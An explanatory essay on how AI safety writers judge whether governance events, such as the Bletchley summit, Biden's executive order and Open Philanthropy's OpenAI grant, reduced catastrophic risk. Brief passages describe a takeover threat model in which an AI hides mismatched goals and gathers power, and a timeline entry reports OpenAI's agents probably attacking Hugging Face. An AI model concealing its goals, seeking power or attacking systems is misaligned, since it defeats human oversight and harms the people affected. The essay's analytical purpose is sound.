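# How the AI safety community judges whether AI governance events did more good than harm

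## What these retrospectives are and who writes them

People who work to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often look back at an event and ask whether it made that catastrophe more or less likely. One such event came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later, in *Dialogue on the Claim*, johnswentworth (2023) defended the view that the firing had on balance reduced the risk from advanced AI. The other participant leaned towards the opposite view, but both assumed that the firing should be judged by its effect on that risk.

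A retrospective is a written review of what an event caused and what people should learn from it. Writers tend to call it a post-mortem when the event failed.

### Who the evaluators are and what they fear

The AI safety community is a network of researchers, funders, campaigners and forum writers whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It has no membership list or common leadership. Some members work at universities and charities, and others work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many publish on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The community has drawn people and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

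They worry about systems more general than the AI of the 2010s. On the podcast AXRP, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. He added that the definition is imprecise because nobody understands general intelligence well. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which at the time shared its work on large-scale risks with a project called Open Philanthropy, explained the concern in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It said that systems that match humans at many tasks might plausibly arrive this century and could do enormous good, but could also bring deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents.

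The AI safety community disagrees about how an accident could become a catastrophe. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists. Most of them used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss short of it. The most common story among them was a takeover by an AI whose goals differ from those of its operators. In this story, somebody builds a highly capable system, which perhaps hides the mismatch so that nobody corrects it, and it gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. Seven respondents accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Others feared misuse, or a slower decay in which human institutions collapse and people lose influence. McLean chose people who already took the danger at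 least somewhat seriously, so his counts can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole.

The community judges events as it does because it is concerned about a loss that nobody could ever repair. Someone who believes the whole human future is at stake will care more about a small change in the probability of losing it than about most of an event's other effects, such as those on a company's share price or the careers of the people involved. They can therefore compare a boardroom quarrel with a state law, because each may change that probability.

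### Net effect, sign and counterfactual

The net effect of an event is the difference between the expected harm from AI with the event and the expected harm without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent after a government passed a certain law and would have been 11 percent without it. The law was then net positive, because it lowered the risk by one percentage point after counting all its side effects. If the figures were reversed, it would have been net negative. The sign of the effect is whether it was positive or negative, and the size is how much the event changed the expected harm.

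The counterfactual is the world without the law. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator has to argue for some picture of it. Two people who agree on every recorded fact may still disagree about whether the law did more good than harm because they picture that world differently.

Even people who have spent their careers on AI safety doubt that the work does more good than harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on the odds that AI safety work does good: "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." If the possible good and the possible harm are equally large, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected gain of only two percent of the stake (0.51 minus 0.49). Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in, which makes sense if the stake is big enough. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety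 efforts have been net positive so far at perhaps 60 percent, but says he holds that figure very loosely.

### Five kinds of retrospective

Campaigners write some retrospectives to mark anniversaries. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A year later FLI's executive director conceded in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had not paused and that "If anything they have sped up". He then listed what governments had done that year, including an American executive order, an international summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act, and renewed the letter's demands. Aguirre is frank about the failed aim but much weaker on cause, because he does not argue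 that the letter led to any of these actions. FLI is still campaigning, so it has good reason to leave that question open.

Participants write accounts of what they and their colleagues did. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade, and that their work helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". Insiders can report plans and motives that were never made public, but they also choose which ones to include. Their accounts usually discuss the future as well. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reproduces Ngo's list of four current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes, including trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more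 seriously and placing too much trust in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff.

Debates on forums are faster and rougher. In the *Dialogue on the Claim*, two people wrote back and forth for a couple of hours, trying to find their cruxes, the points on which their verdicts depended. When one proposed the board's conduct as a crux, the other replied that it was "not a crux for me" and asked whether the damage could really be large enough to change whether the net effect was good or bad. The format is useful because each side has to say what would change its mind, but in this case both were guessing about events only days old.

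Interview studies collect the views of many people who would never write a retrospective. McLean ended his interviews with 17 specialists by asking whether the community had made any big mistakes. He found no consensus, and he reported the number of people who expressed each view as a minimum because he did not raise every theme with every person.

Outsiders also write retrospectives, usually with less interest in the probability of catastrophe. Six months after the pause letter, the news site Axios published *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), whose headline measures the letter against its literal request for a pause. The remaining kind is funders' reviews of their own grants.

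### A formal review: the 2015 research call

In the first half of 2015, FLI invited researchers to propose projects that would keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk was the main backer. The call was the first wave of a $10 million programme that he funded, according to Good Ventures' public grant entry, *Future of Life Institute*. FLI announced 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000, or roughly a sixth. It valued the grant both for the work of the additional projects and for the less tangible benefit of supporting the field's first formal call for proposals.

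Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses the grant after the projects had been running for a year and a half. Most of the judgements come from two staff members, Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel. They first asked whether the grant had let the funder take part in selecting proposals as it had hoped, and concluded that it mostly had. Dario Amodei, then one of the funder's scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He spoke up for 11 proposals at the end of the first round, and 10 of them advanced. The panel eventually funded four of those 10 and rejected four, and it is unclear from the notes whether the other two were rejected or withdrawn.

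Dewey and Lempel thought Amodei's presence was probably a net benefit, because the four proposals would likely have been rejected in the first round without him, and they went on to survive a second round on their merits. Lempel had reworked the budgets of about ten projects, which the staff thought had likely saved some value. He concluded that the effect of taking part was worth the money, but he was less sure that it was worth the substantial time he had spent. Unusually for a retrospective, he considered what he could have done instead.

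Next came the effects of the research call as a whole. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The funder's staff sorted many of the projects by how much they valued them and by whether the work would have happened anyway:

| Projects | Staff's judgement in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the call |
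| 6, on policy and strategy | At least some of them somewhat likely to have happened anyway; the funder would probably not have backed them itself |
| 8, within effective altruism | Somewhat likely that the recipients would have done similar work regardless |
| 2, to a training charity and its summer programme | Likely valuable |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, and the staff said they had low confidence in several of the judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth. They were also cautious about indirect effects. A National Science Foundation official had approached the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's own calls. The staff believed an earlier FLI open letter had partly prompted the approach, but could not say whether the research call had also contributed.

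The hardest question was which projects Open Philanthropy's own money had made possible. About eight of the 37 were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but its staff noted that FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming everyone else's grants. This is a question of replaceability, the degree to which somebody else would have done the same thing. Of the eight, six seemed to have gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than the staff expected. The staff judged that their money's marginal effect on wider benefits, such as the greater legitimacy of safety research, was "probably relatively small", because the call would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy.

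The staff had grown more worried about researchers who relabel work they would have done anyway as safety research. They had also raised their estimate of how much academics such as Russell can influence government funding calls.

The review has several limits. FLI staff saw the text before publication, and Dewey had helped FLI run the call before he joined the funder. The funder's staff left most projects unnamed to protect reputations, so outsiders can't check the grades. A larger problem is that they judged the grants throughout by how much the field grew. They assumed that a bigger AI safety field means less risk, and mentioned harm only in passing, as the remote possibility that Amodei had kept money from projects that would have damaged the field. Nine years later, Ngo challenged that assumption. If safety researchers sped up the technology they feared, a grant that added more of them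 could have met every goal in the 2017 review and still done more harm than good.

### A good decision and a good outcome

Whether an event turned out well is a separate question from whether someone was right to bring it about. Suppose campaigners have good evidence that a letter has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 30 percent chance of raising it by one point. In expectation, the letter lowers the risk by 0.4 points (0.7 minus 0.3). If the letter instead raises the risk, it did harm, but the decision to publish it was still sound. A careless decision can also turn out well. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge the quality of a decision by its result. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, makes this mistake easier because a bad result then looks like something the decision-maker should have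 foreseen. By the same reasoning, the two disappointing projects in the 2017 review don't prove that the funder chose badly, since anyone who pays for uncertain research should expect some of it to stall.

In practice the two questions easily run together. Two weeks after Altman's firing, the forum writer Wei Dai commented on the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* about the effective altruists' dealings with OpenAI, including the board seat they had gained by backing it. He asked how much of this people had "intended / carefully considered", and which parts they still endorsed in retrospect. The first part of his question is about the decision, but people answering the second could easily mix the decision with what had just happened.

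A commenter on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, the first part of Ngo's series, made a related objection. The commenter suggested that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that any public warning about AGI would inspire some people to build it. If so, the commenter wrote, "it's not clear that mistakes were made", because perhaps no feasible course would have gone much better. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, the forum version of McLean's findings, similarly defended the community's long neglect of politics, arguing that its early members had so little political talent that focusing on technical work may have been "rational and correct at the time".

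Both defences depend on what the alternatives were, which makes them hard to prove or refute. In his replies, Ngo offers a test that compares plans by what happens if the reasoning behind them is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, meant to work out a theory of intelligent agents before it built anything. Ngo credits it with a plan that "failed gracefully", because a failure at that first step would do little damage. Some readers disputed his description of the institute's plans, but the test itself is sound, and an evaluator can apply it using only the information people had when they chose.

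### The episodes

Six episodes supply the worked cases from here on.

- March 2017: Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board.
- March 2023: FLI publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, a company's own rules that tie the danger of its models to the safeguards it must have in place; by 2026 *Have we already lost* judges that the approach seems unlikely to work.
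- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within a week.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
- July 2026: OpenAI finds that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

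## The yardsticks: what counts as good or bad for safety

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given event, so evaluators look at things they believe raise or lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as whether companies test their models more carefully than before. Nine of these yardsticks recur in retrospectives.

### Nine yardsticks

Many evaluators first ask whether the event brought powerful AI nearer or delayed it. Extra time lets researchers work on methods of control and lets governments hire experts and write laws. An event can gain time by slowing the training of new models or lose it by drawing money and talent into the field. The indicators to watch are investment, the size of training runs and tests of what new models can do. *Have we already lost* cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete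 has grown exponentially. A single event rarely has a visible effect on such a trend, so most claims about time gained are guesses. A delay is also worth less if developers accumulate computing power in the meantime and then catch up quickly, a problem the community calls overhang.

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because a rival might get ahead. Meetings between rivals can ease this pressure, while rules that bind only the careful companies can increase it by giving others the lead. Evaluators can check how long companies test a model before release, and whether they cite competitors when they loosen their own rules. They may still disagree about whether the same fact is good or bad for safety. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced investments that brought the French total to about $112 billion. Wildeford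 (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, welcomed the money, partly because it could give the United States a democratic competitor. Someone who thinks that each new competitor makes the others hurry would count the investments as harmful.

A binding rule helps only while it is in force and somebody enforces it. Much of the evidence is in the rule's text: which developers it covers, the penalty for a breach, and who can repeal it. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute because a president can cancel it without a legislature or a court.

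Companies also take steps the law doesn't require, and evaluators usually count these separately. Outsiders can look for published safety policies, independent tests before a release, and delays after bad test results. A published policy is weak evidence by itself because, according to *Have we already lost*, many contain nothing about withdrawing a model.

Polls, speeches and budgets make awareness among the public and officials easier to track. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion thread from November 2023, one participant recalled that the Australian minister Ed Husic had dismissed catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. In August a senior adviser to his department had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony. By November Husic was representing Australia at a summit whose declaration acknowledged that risk.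 Awareness can also do harm if warnings inspire people to build AGI, as a commenter on Ngo's series suggested.

Campaigners can also gain or lose credibility and allies. Invitations from officials and a wide range of co-signatories on a letter are signs of gains. Some losses aren't visible. Schmied quotes Karnofsky's worry that a person who does great safety work might annoy one crucial individual and so do net harm.

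Polarisation means that people's views on AI safety come to depend on their political party, so each change of government can undo the last one's work. Pollsters can measure the gap between the parties' voters, and roll-call votes show the gap between legislators. A commenter on *Have we already lost* objected to the post's insults against the Trump administration, arguing that nobody can solve a national coordination problem if half the voters believe "you hate them unconditionally".

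Concentration of power is a difficult yardstick because both more and less of it carry risks. Strict rules may leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or one government, which reduces the number of people who could misuse it but makes it easier for its owners to seize control. In *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, Karnofsky says he fears a takeover by AI and also one by the wrong humans, and that "making one better can make the other worse". An evaluator can count the companies able to train the most capable models, but still has to decide whether a higher count is better for safety.

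The last yardstick is whether an event creates false reassurance by persuading people that somebody has the problem under control when nobody does. Critics call it safety-washing when a company encourages that belief for its own benefit. False reassurance is hard to observe because the harm is what people then fail to do. The clearest sign is probably an official who cites a voluntary commitment as the reason for not passing a law.

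### Schmied's list of harms

A retrospective that looks only for benefits will find some. Schmied published a list in June 2026 of the ways in which safety work could do harm. He included only those he takes seriously:

- Governance work has very uneven results. Bad regulation can make things worse, and some measures could raise the risk of conflict between great powers.
- Activists can turn people against their cause.
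- A takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and many safety measures make the human kind relatively more likely.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make those systems hostile to the people who control them.
- Future AI systems may have moral status of their own. In that case preventing human extinction would be worth less, and strict control could itself be a serious wrong.
- Misleading or weak safety work can create false confidence.
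- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members may become less honest and reason less well.
- Safety work can speed up AI through its technical results, the people it trains, the money it attracts and the attention it draws. To varying degrees, it contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

He considered several other harms but judged them minor. One was "crying wolf", where the community loses credibility because the disaster it predicted never happens. He doubts this matters much, because many safety researchers no longer express great confidence in disaster.

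A commenter called titotal added that effective altruists could pass on flawed moral views or habits of reasoning to future AI, that frightened people could turn to violence, and that the focus on AI could draw attention away from a more pressing threat. Schmied found these interesting but probably not major. On LessWrong, where Schmied also posted the piece, another commenter pointed out that security software has often introduced security holes because it runs with high privileges. Tools for monitoring and restraining AI could do the same.

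Jamie Harris also argued that if AI turns out to be mostly safe, the movement will have delayed AI's benefits and diverted talent and money from better uses. Schmied answered that delay is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which holds that almost everything of value lies in the far future. This disagreement is about values, so evidence about a particular letter or law could not settle it. A person who cares a lot about patients alive today needs a tenth yardstick for lost benefits, which most of the community's retrospectives lack.

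The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* makes a more sweeping argument from three assumptions: AI systems will inevitably fail at some point, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures allow systems to become more powerful before they fail. Under those assumptions, a safety measure postpones the accident and makes it bigger, so its expected value is negative. The argument depends mainly on the first assumption, because if safety work has a fair chance of preventing the worst failure altogether, that chance may outweigh the larger damage when prevention fails.

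### The net effect as a sum

The yardsticks become a verdict only when somebody adds them up. If the simplifying assumption is that all catastrophes are equally bad, the net effect of an event is

net effect = P(catastrophe with the event) − P(catastrophe without the event)

where P stands for probability, so a negative number is net positive for safety. To estimate it, an evaluator can split it into channels, one for each yardstick:

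net effect ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is how far the event moved a yardstick compared with the world without the event, and the weight w is how many percentage points a one-unit change in that yardstick adds to or subtracts from the probability of catastrophe. The sum is an approximation that works when the changes are small and the channels do not affect each other much. It goes wrong if the evaluator counts the same effect twice, for example once as awareness and again as the law that awareness produced.

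Suppose a country passes a law requiring safety tests, and two evaluators, Asha and Ben, agree on all of the law's effects. The figures below are invented.

| Channel | Movement (units) | Asha's weight | Asha's result | Ben's weight | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety practice | +2 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Official awareness | +1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
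| Race pressure from abroad | +1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Polarisation | +1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Net effect (percentage points) | | | −0.20 | | +0.20 |

Asha and Ben agree that the law improved testing and awareness but increased race pressure and polarisation. Yet Asha concludes that it cut the risk of catastrophe, say from 10 percent to 9.8, while Ben concludes that it raised the risk to 10.2. They differ only in how much weight they give race pressure, and the law's net effect changes from reducing risk to raising it when that weight passes 0.40. To settle the disagreement, they would need evidence about how much racing adds to the danger in general, rather than more facts about the law.

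The sum also leaves out any channel nobody has thought of. In the discussion of Schmied's list, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the effects people know of are a tiny and biased sample of all the effects. In this example, one missing channel worth a quarter of a percentage point could overturn either verdict. Schmied thinks people can still make reasonable guesses, but he admits the list is unlikely to be complete.

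### The Bletchley Park summit, judged twice

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but took on no legal duties.

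The summit also produced more practical results, which *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* describes. Britain turned its AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, with £100 million in initial funding but no regulatory powers. The summit's chair announced a scientific report on AI risk, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seven companies had sent the government accounts of their safety policies. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

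Early verdicts on the Bletchley summit were mostly favourable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) called the declaration an important step forward. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues judged the summit "largely a success", and in *On the UK Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "a net highly positive event versus not having it". But the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* was subtitled "Good optics, less substance", and the campaign group Control AI objected that the governments had left out the risk of extinction.

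The Paris summit followed fifteen months later, and the French government renamed it the AI Action Summit. Its final statement dealt mainly with inclusion, diversity and energy use, and Wildeford criticised it for omitting the dangers of misuse and loss of control that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote "It's over" about the hope for international coordination. The think tank CSIS, in *France’s AI Action Summit*, reported that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the change in an article titled *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

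The table scores the summits on five yardsticks at the two dates.

| Yardstick | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official awareness | Better: governments jointly acknowledged a possible catastrophe | Worse: the Paris statement omitted it |
| Race dynamics | Slightly better: China and the United States backed one text | Worse: French and American leaders talked of winning |
| Binding rules | No change | No change |
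| Company practice | Slightly better: seven companies described their policies | Better: most leading Western developers had published safety frameworks |
| False reassurance | A risk, since nobody could enforce the promises | A more visible risk: the French company Mistral had missed its promised framework, with little criticism |

Company practice improved partly because 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks before the Paris summit. Mowshowitz, despite his despair, thought these frameworks would likely be the summits' concrete legacy.

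Some results of the Bletchley summit survived the change in political mood. Bengio's report appeared as planned, with 298 pages and about 100 expert authors, although the French organisers gave it only a side event. Britain's institute had counterparts abroad, and they had formed a ten-member network. China, France and India had also set up similar bodies, but Wildeford observed that these mostly combined existing organisations and that the French and Indian ones brought no new resources. The European Policy Centre, in *The Paris Summit*, still listed the declaration, the first institutes and the report as concrete results of Bletchley.

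The Paris summit revealed little about anything that had happened in 2023. Mowshowitz had declared Bletchley a success because of the promise of two more summits, which depended on future governments. When Paris went badly, his main reason for that verdict weakened. An evaluator who had put most weight on the British institute and the company policies had much less reason to revise. Paris going badly also doesn't show that Bletchley did harm. The Trump administration would presumably have opposed talk of AI risk in any case, and without Bletchley there might have been no report or network to outlast that opposition. Wildeford also warned against recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest event. He wrote that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and that he expected it to change again.

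### The executive order of October 2023

Two days before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025), it required developers of high-risk systems to share safety test results with the government before releasing those systems to the public. It also required federal agencies to set standards for such tests.

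Biden's executive order did more to create binding rules than anything agreed at Bletchley, because it placed a duty on companies under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. In November 2023, Mowshowitz called both events important milestones, though he noted that the order left out legal liability for developers and had yet to turn into tangible policy. The summit also seemed to help awareness. The Australian participant in the forum thread felt more hopeful after Australia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

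Its weakness was that it did not last. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he issued a new order telling his advisers to identify any actions under the old one that might obstruct the new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). If the main danger comes from later, more capable systems, a reporting duty that ends before they arrive fails to serve most of its purpose.

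The revocation affected the order's offshoots unevenly. The US AI Safety Institute had about 30 employees in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It did not disappear automatically because it had its own legal basis, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* (2025) pointed out. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* (2026), a private reference site, records that in June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission centred on standards, national security and competitiveness. The organisation survived, but how much credit the order deserves for that also depends on how much of the original work continued. The order's threshold for singling out models, more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, also survived in the safety framework Microsoft published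 around the time of the Paris summit.

The order might have done harm on one yardstick, polarisation. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, notes that Trump was keeping a campaign promise by rescinding it. The order may have given his campaign a target and so tied AI safety more closely to one party, but it is at least as plausible that his administration would have taken the same line without it. Some experts in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* thought companies would feel free to resist safety efforts after the repeal, while others expected the careful companies to go on shaping the rules.

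The revocation also reduced the value of the voluntary commitments companies made at the summits. Mowshowitz argued that such commitments make sense only if there are few relevant companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments would step in if things went wrong. The revocation ended a reporting duty that had helped outsiders see what companies were doing. Adding up the effects of each channel separately misses interactions like this.

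### Criteria written in advance

An evaluator who can choose among nine yardsticks after an event can almost always find a success. Suppose the event has no effect, and each yardstick is equally likely to rise or fall afterwards, independently of the others. The probability that at least one improves is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or about 99.8 percent. If the evaluator names three yardsticks beforehand and requires all of them to improve, the probability of success by luck is (1/2)³, or 12.5 percent. Writing the criteria down early also lets readers catch an evaluator who drops a yardstick because the result was embarrassing.

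The British government did publish criteria, listing five objectives in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included a shared understanding of the risks and a process for further international collaboration. The chair's closing statement went through the objectives and cited the declaration as evidence for the first two. Mowshowitz complained that the official account declared the objectives "technically achieved so one can also declare victory". The objectives were vague enough for a signed text to satisfy them, and the government was assessing its own summit.

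Other people graded the summit against their expectations. A commenter in the forum thread gave the declaration's wording "maybe B+" because it was slightly better than expected. A pessimist would give the same outcome a higher grade than an optimist would, so these grades don't show whether the summit made the world safer.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published more testable criteria a month before the Paris summit. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues said the summit should secure the future of the series, win senior engagement from both the United States and China, and show progress on earlier safety commitments. By those standards, Paris had mixed results. The series continued, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gave February 2026 as the date of the next summit, in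 India. The United States sent its vice-president, but he attacked excessive regulation of AI in his speech. Wildeford's list of countries that signed at Bletchley but refused at Paris does not include China. Companies published most of the frameworks they had promised, and the scientific report also appeared.

This score is less bleak than Mowshowitz's verdict, partly because the GovAI researchers had not made the wording of the final statement a separate test, and the wording angered the critics most. Criteria written in advance can leave out something important, as these arguably did. An evaluator may add one afterwards, but should label it as an addition and apply it to the successes as well.

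## What would have happened otherwise: the $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge the result, as GovAI later did for the Paris summit.

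The counterfactual is a world in which Open Philanthropy did not make the grant. To work out what would have happened, an evaluator can ask who else would have funded OpenAI, how much sooner or later events would have occurred, what the documents show about each decision, and how similar organisations fared.

### The case for the grant and the test for renewing it

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasoning on a public page, which OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It thought a close relationship with one of them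 would help make safety research a respectable career. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

The funder said it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It thought OpenAI would fairly likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also expected that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. Critics later objected to this remark because extra money can help a laboratory build dangerous systems sooner. The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

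The funder planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewal. It would then ask whether OpenAI looked like "a significant positive force" for safety, and/or whether the funder's involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI to become one. Only the second question concerns the counterfactual. Because a yes to either was enough, the grant could have passed even if OpenAI's own staff had made it a positive force and Karnofsky had made no difference.

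### Who else would have paid

Let E be the effect that a payment has if nobody else would have made it, and r the probability that somebody else would have. The expected effect is then (1 − r)E. If there was a 90 percent chance that another donor would have made the payment, the donor deserves only a tenth of the credit or blame. To estimate r, an evaluator needs to know who else was interested at the time, how much they could afford, and whether they would have attached the same conditions.

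People can easily use replaceability as an excuse. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Every competitor can reason this way, and then the race happens partly because each of them believed it would happen without them. Another funder is also rarely a complete replacement, since it may give later, give less or want something different in return.

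Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for the grant, replied to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board. After rereading some of the 2016 correspondence and talking to Karnofsky about it, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is hard to dispute, because OpenAI had announced its founding more than a year before the money came. He thought other early donors might have given more, but that OpenAI would most likely have gone back to raising money sooner.

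Another participant replied that most critics were imagining an OpenAI with less money or worse terms from investors, not a world without OpenAI. The participant thought a board seat seemed like a lot to give up, and asked why OpenAI would do so if it had easier ways to raise the money. Moskovitz answered that young companies normally give seats to their major backers, and that Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join in rather than selling it a seat to close a deal.

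His answer makes the money look replaceable, but OpenAI may have gained more than money. One forum writer argued that the partnership gave it moral legitimacy among effective altruists, some of whom went to work there when they might otherwise have criticised it in public. Few other funders could have vouched for OpenAI to the people most worried about AI, so the endorsement was much harder to replace than the cash. One of the grant's defenders agreed that the endorsement mattered more than the $30 million. That defender guessed that people with effective altruist motives had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. But the defender doubted that most of them were there because of the grant, and thought their presence was probably good on balance.

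### How much sooner or later

Since OpenAI would have existed anyway, a more useful question is whether the grant changed when things happened. To answer it, an evaluator needs to know how fast the organisation was spending, when its money would have run out, and how much a month's delay changes the risk. This method fails if a delay has lasting effects, for example if a laboratory runs short of cash just before an important result, loses its best researchers to a rival and never catches up.

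One critic of the grant cited figures that put OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing at $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of about $32 million, so the grant was enough to cover about a year at that rate. Without the grant or any replacement for it, OpenAI would have run short of money about a year earlier than it did, or less than a year earlier if its spending was growing.

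The two sides disagree about what would have happened if OpenAI had run short of money earlier. Moskovitz thought it would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. He hoped the grant had slowed AI progress, presumably because a laboratory funded by donations has less need for the much larger sums that commercial investors provide. Critics think that with less money, OpenAI would have had weaker results to show investors and would have progressed more slowly.

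A timeline that OpenAI published during its legal fight with Musk (OpenAI, 2024) partly supports Moskovitz. According to the timeline, OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and agreed with Musk that summer that the next step was a for-profit company. So they were already moving towards commercial funding within months of the grant, and a shortage of cash might well have hurried them. But they also spent that autumn arguing with Musk over who would control the new company, which would have delayed them however little money they had. OpenAI also had a legal interest in stressing that Musk had agreed.

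Even a small speed-up might matter. A defender of the grant supposed on the forum that it had made the AI race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. A sceptic thought a speed-up of 0.1 percent might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. If transformative AI would otherwise take 20 years, the defender's speed-up is less than two hours and the sceptic's is about a week. Neither had evidence for these percentages, and they had no agreed way to compare a week's delay with a slightly more careful company. This is the same problem of weights that divided Asha and Ben.

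### Thirty draws from an urn

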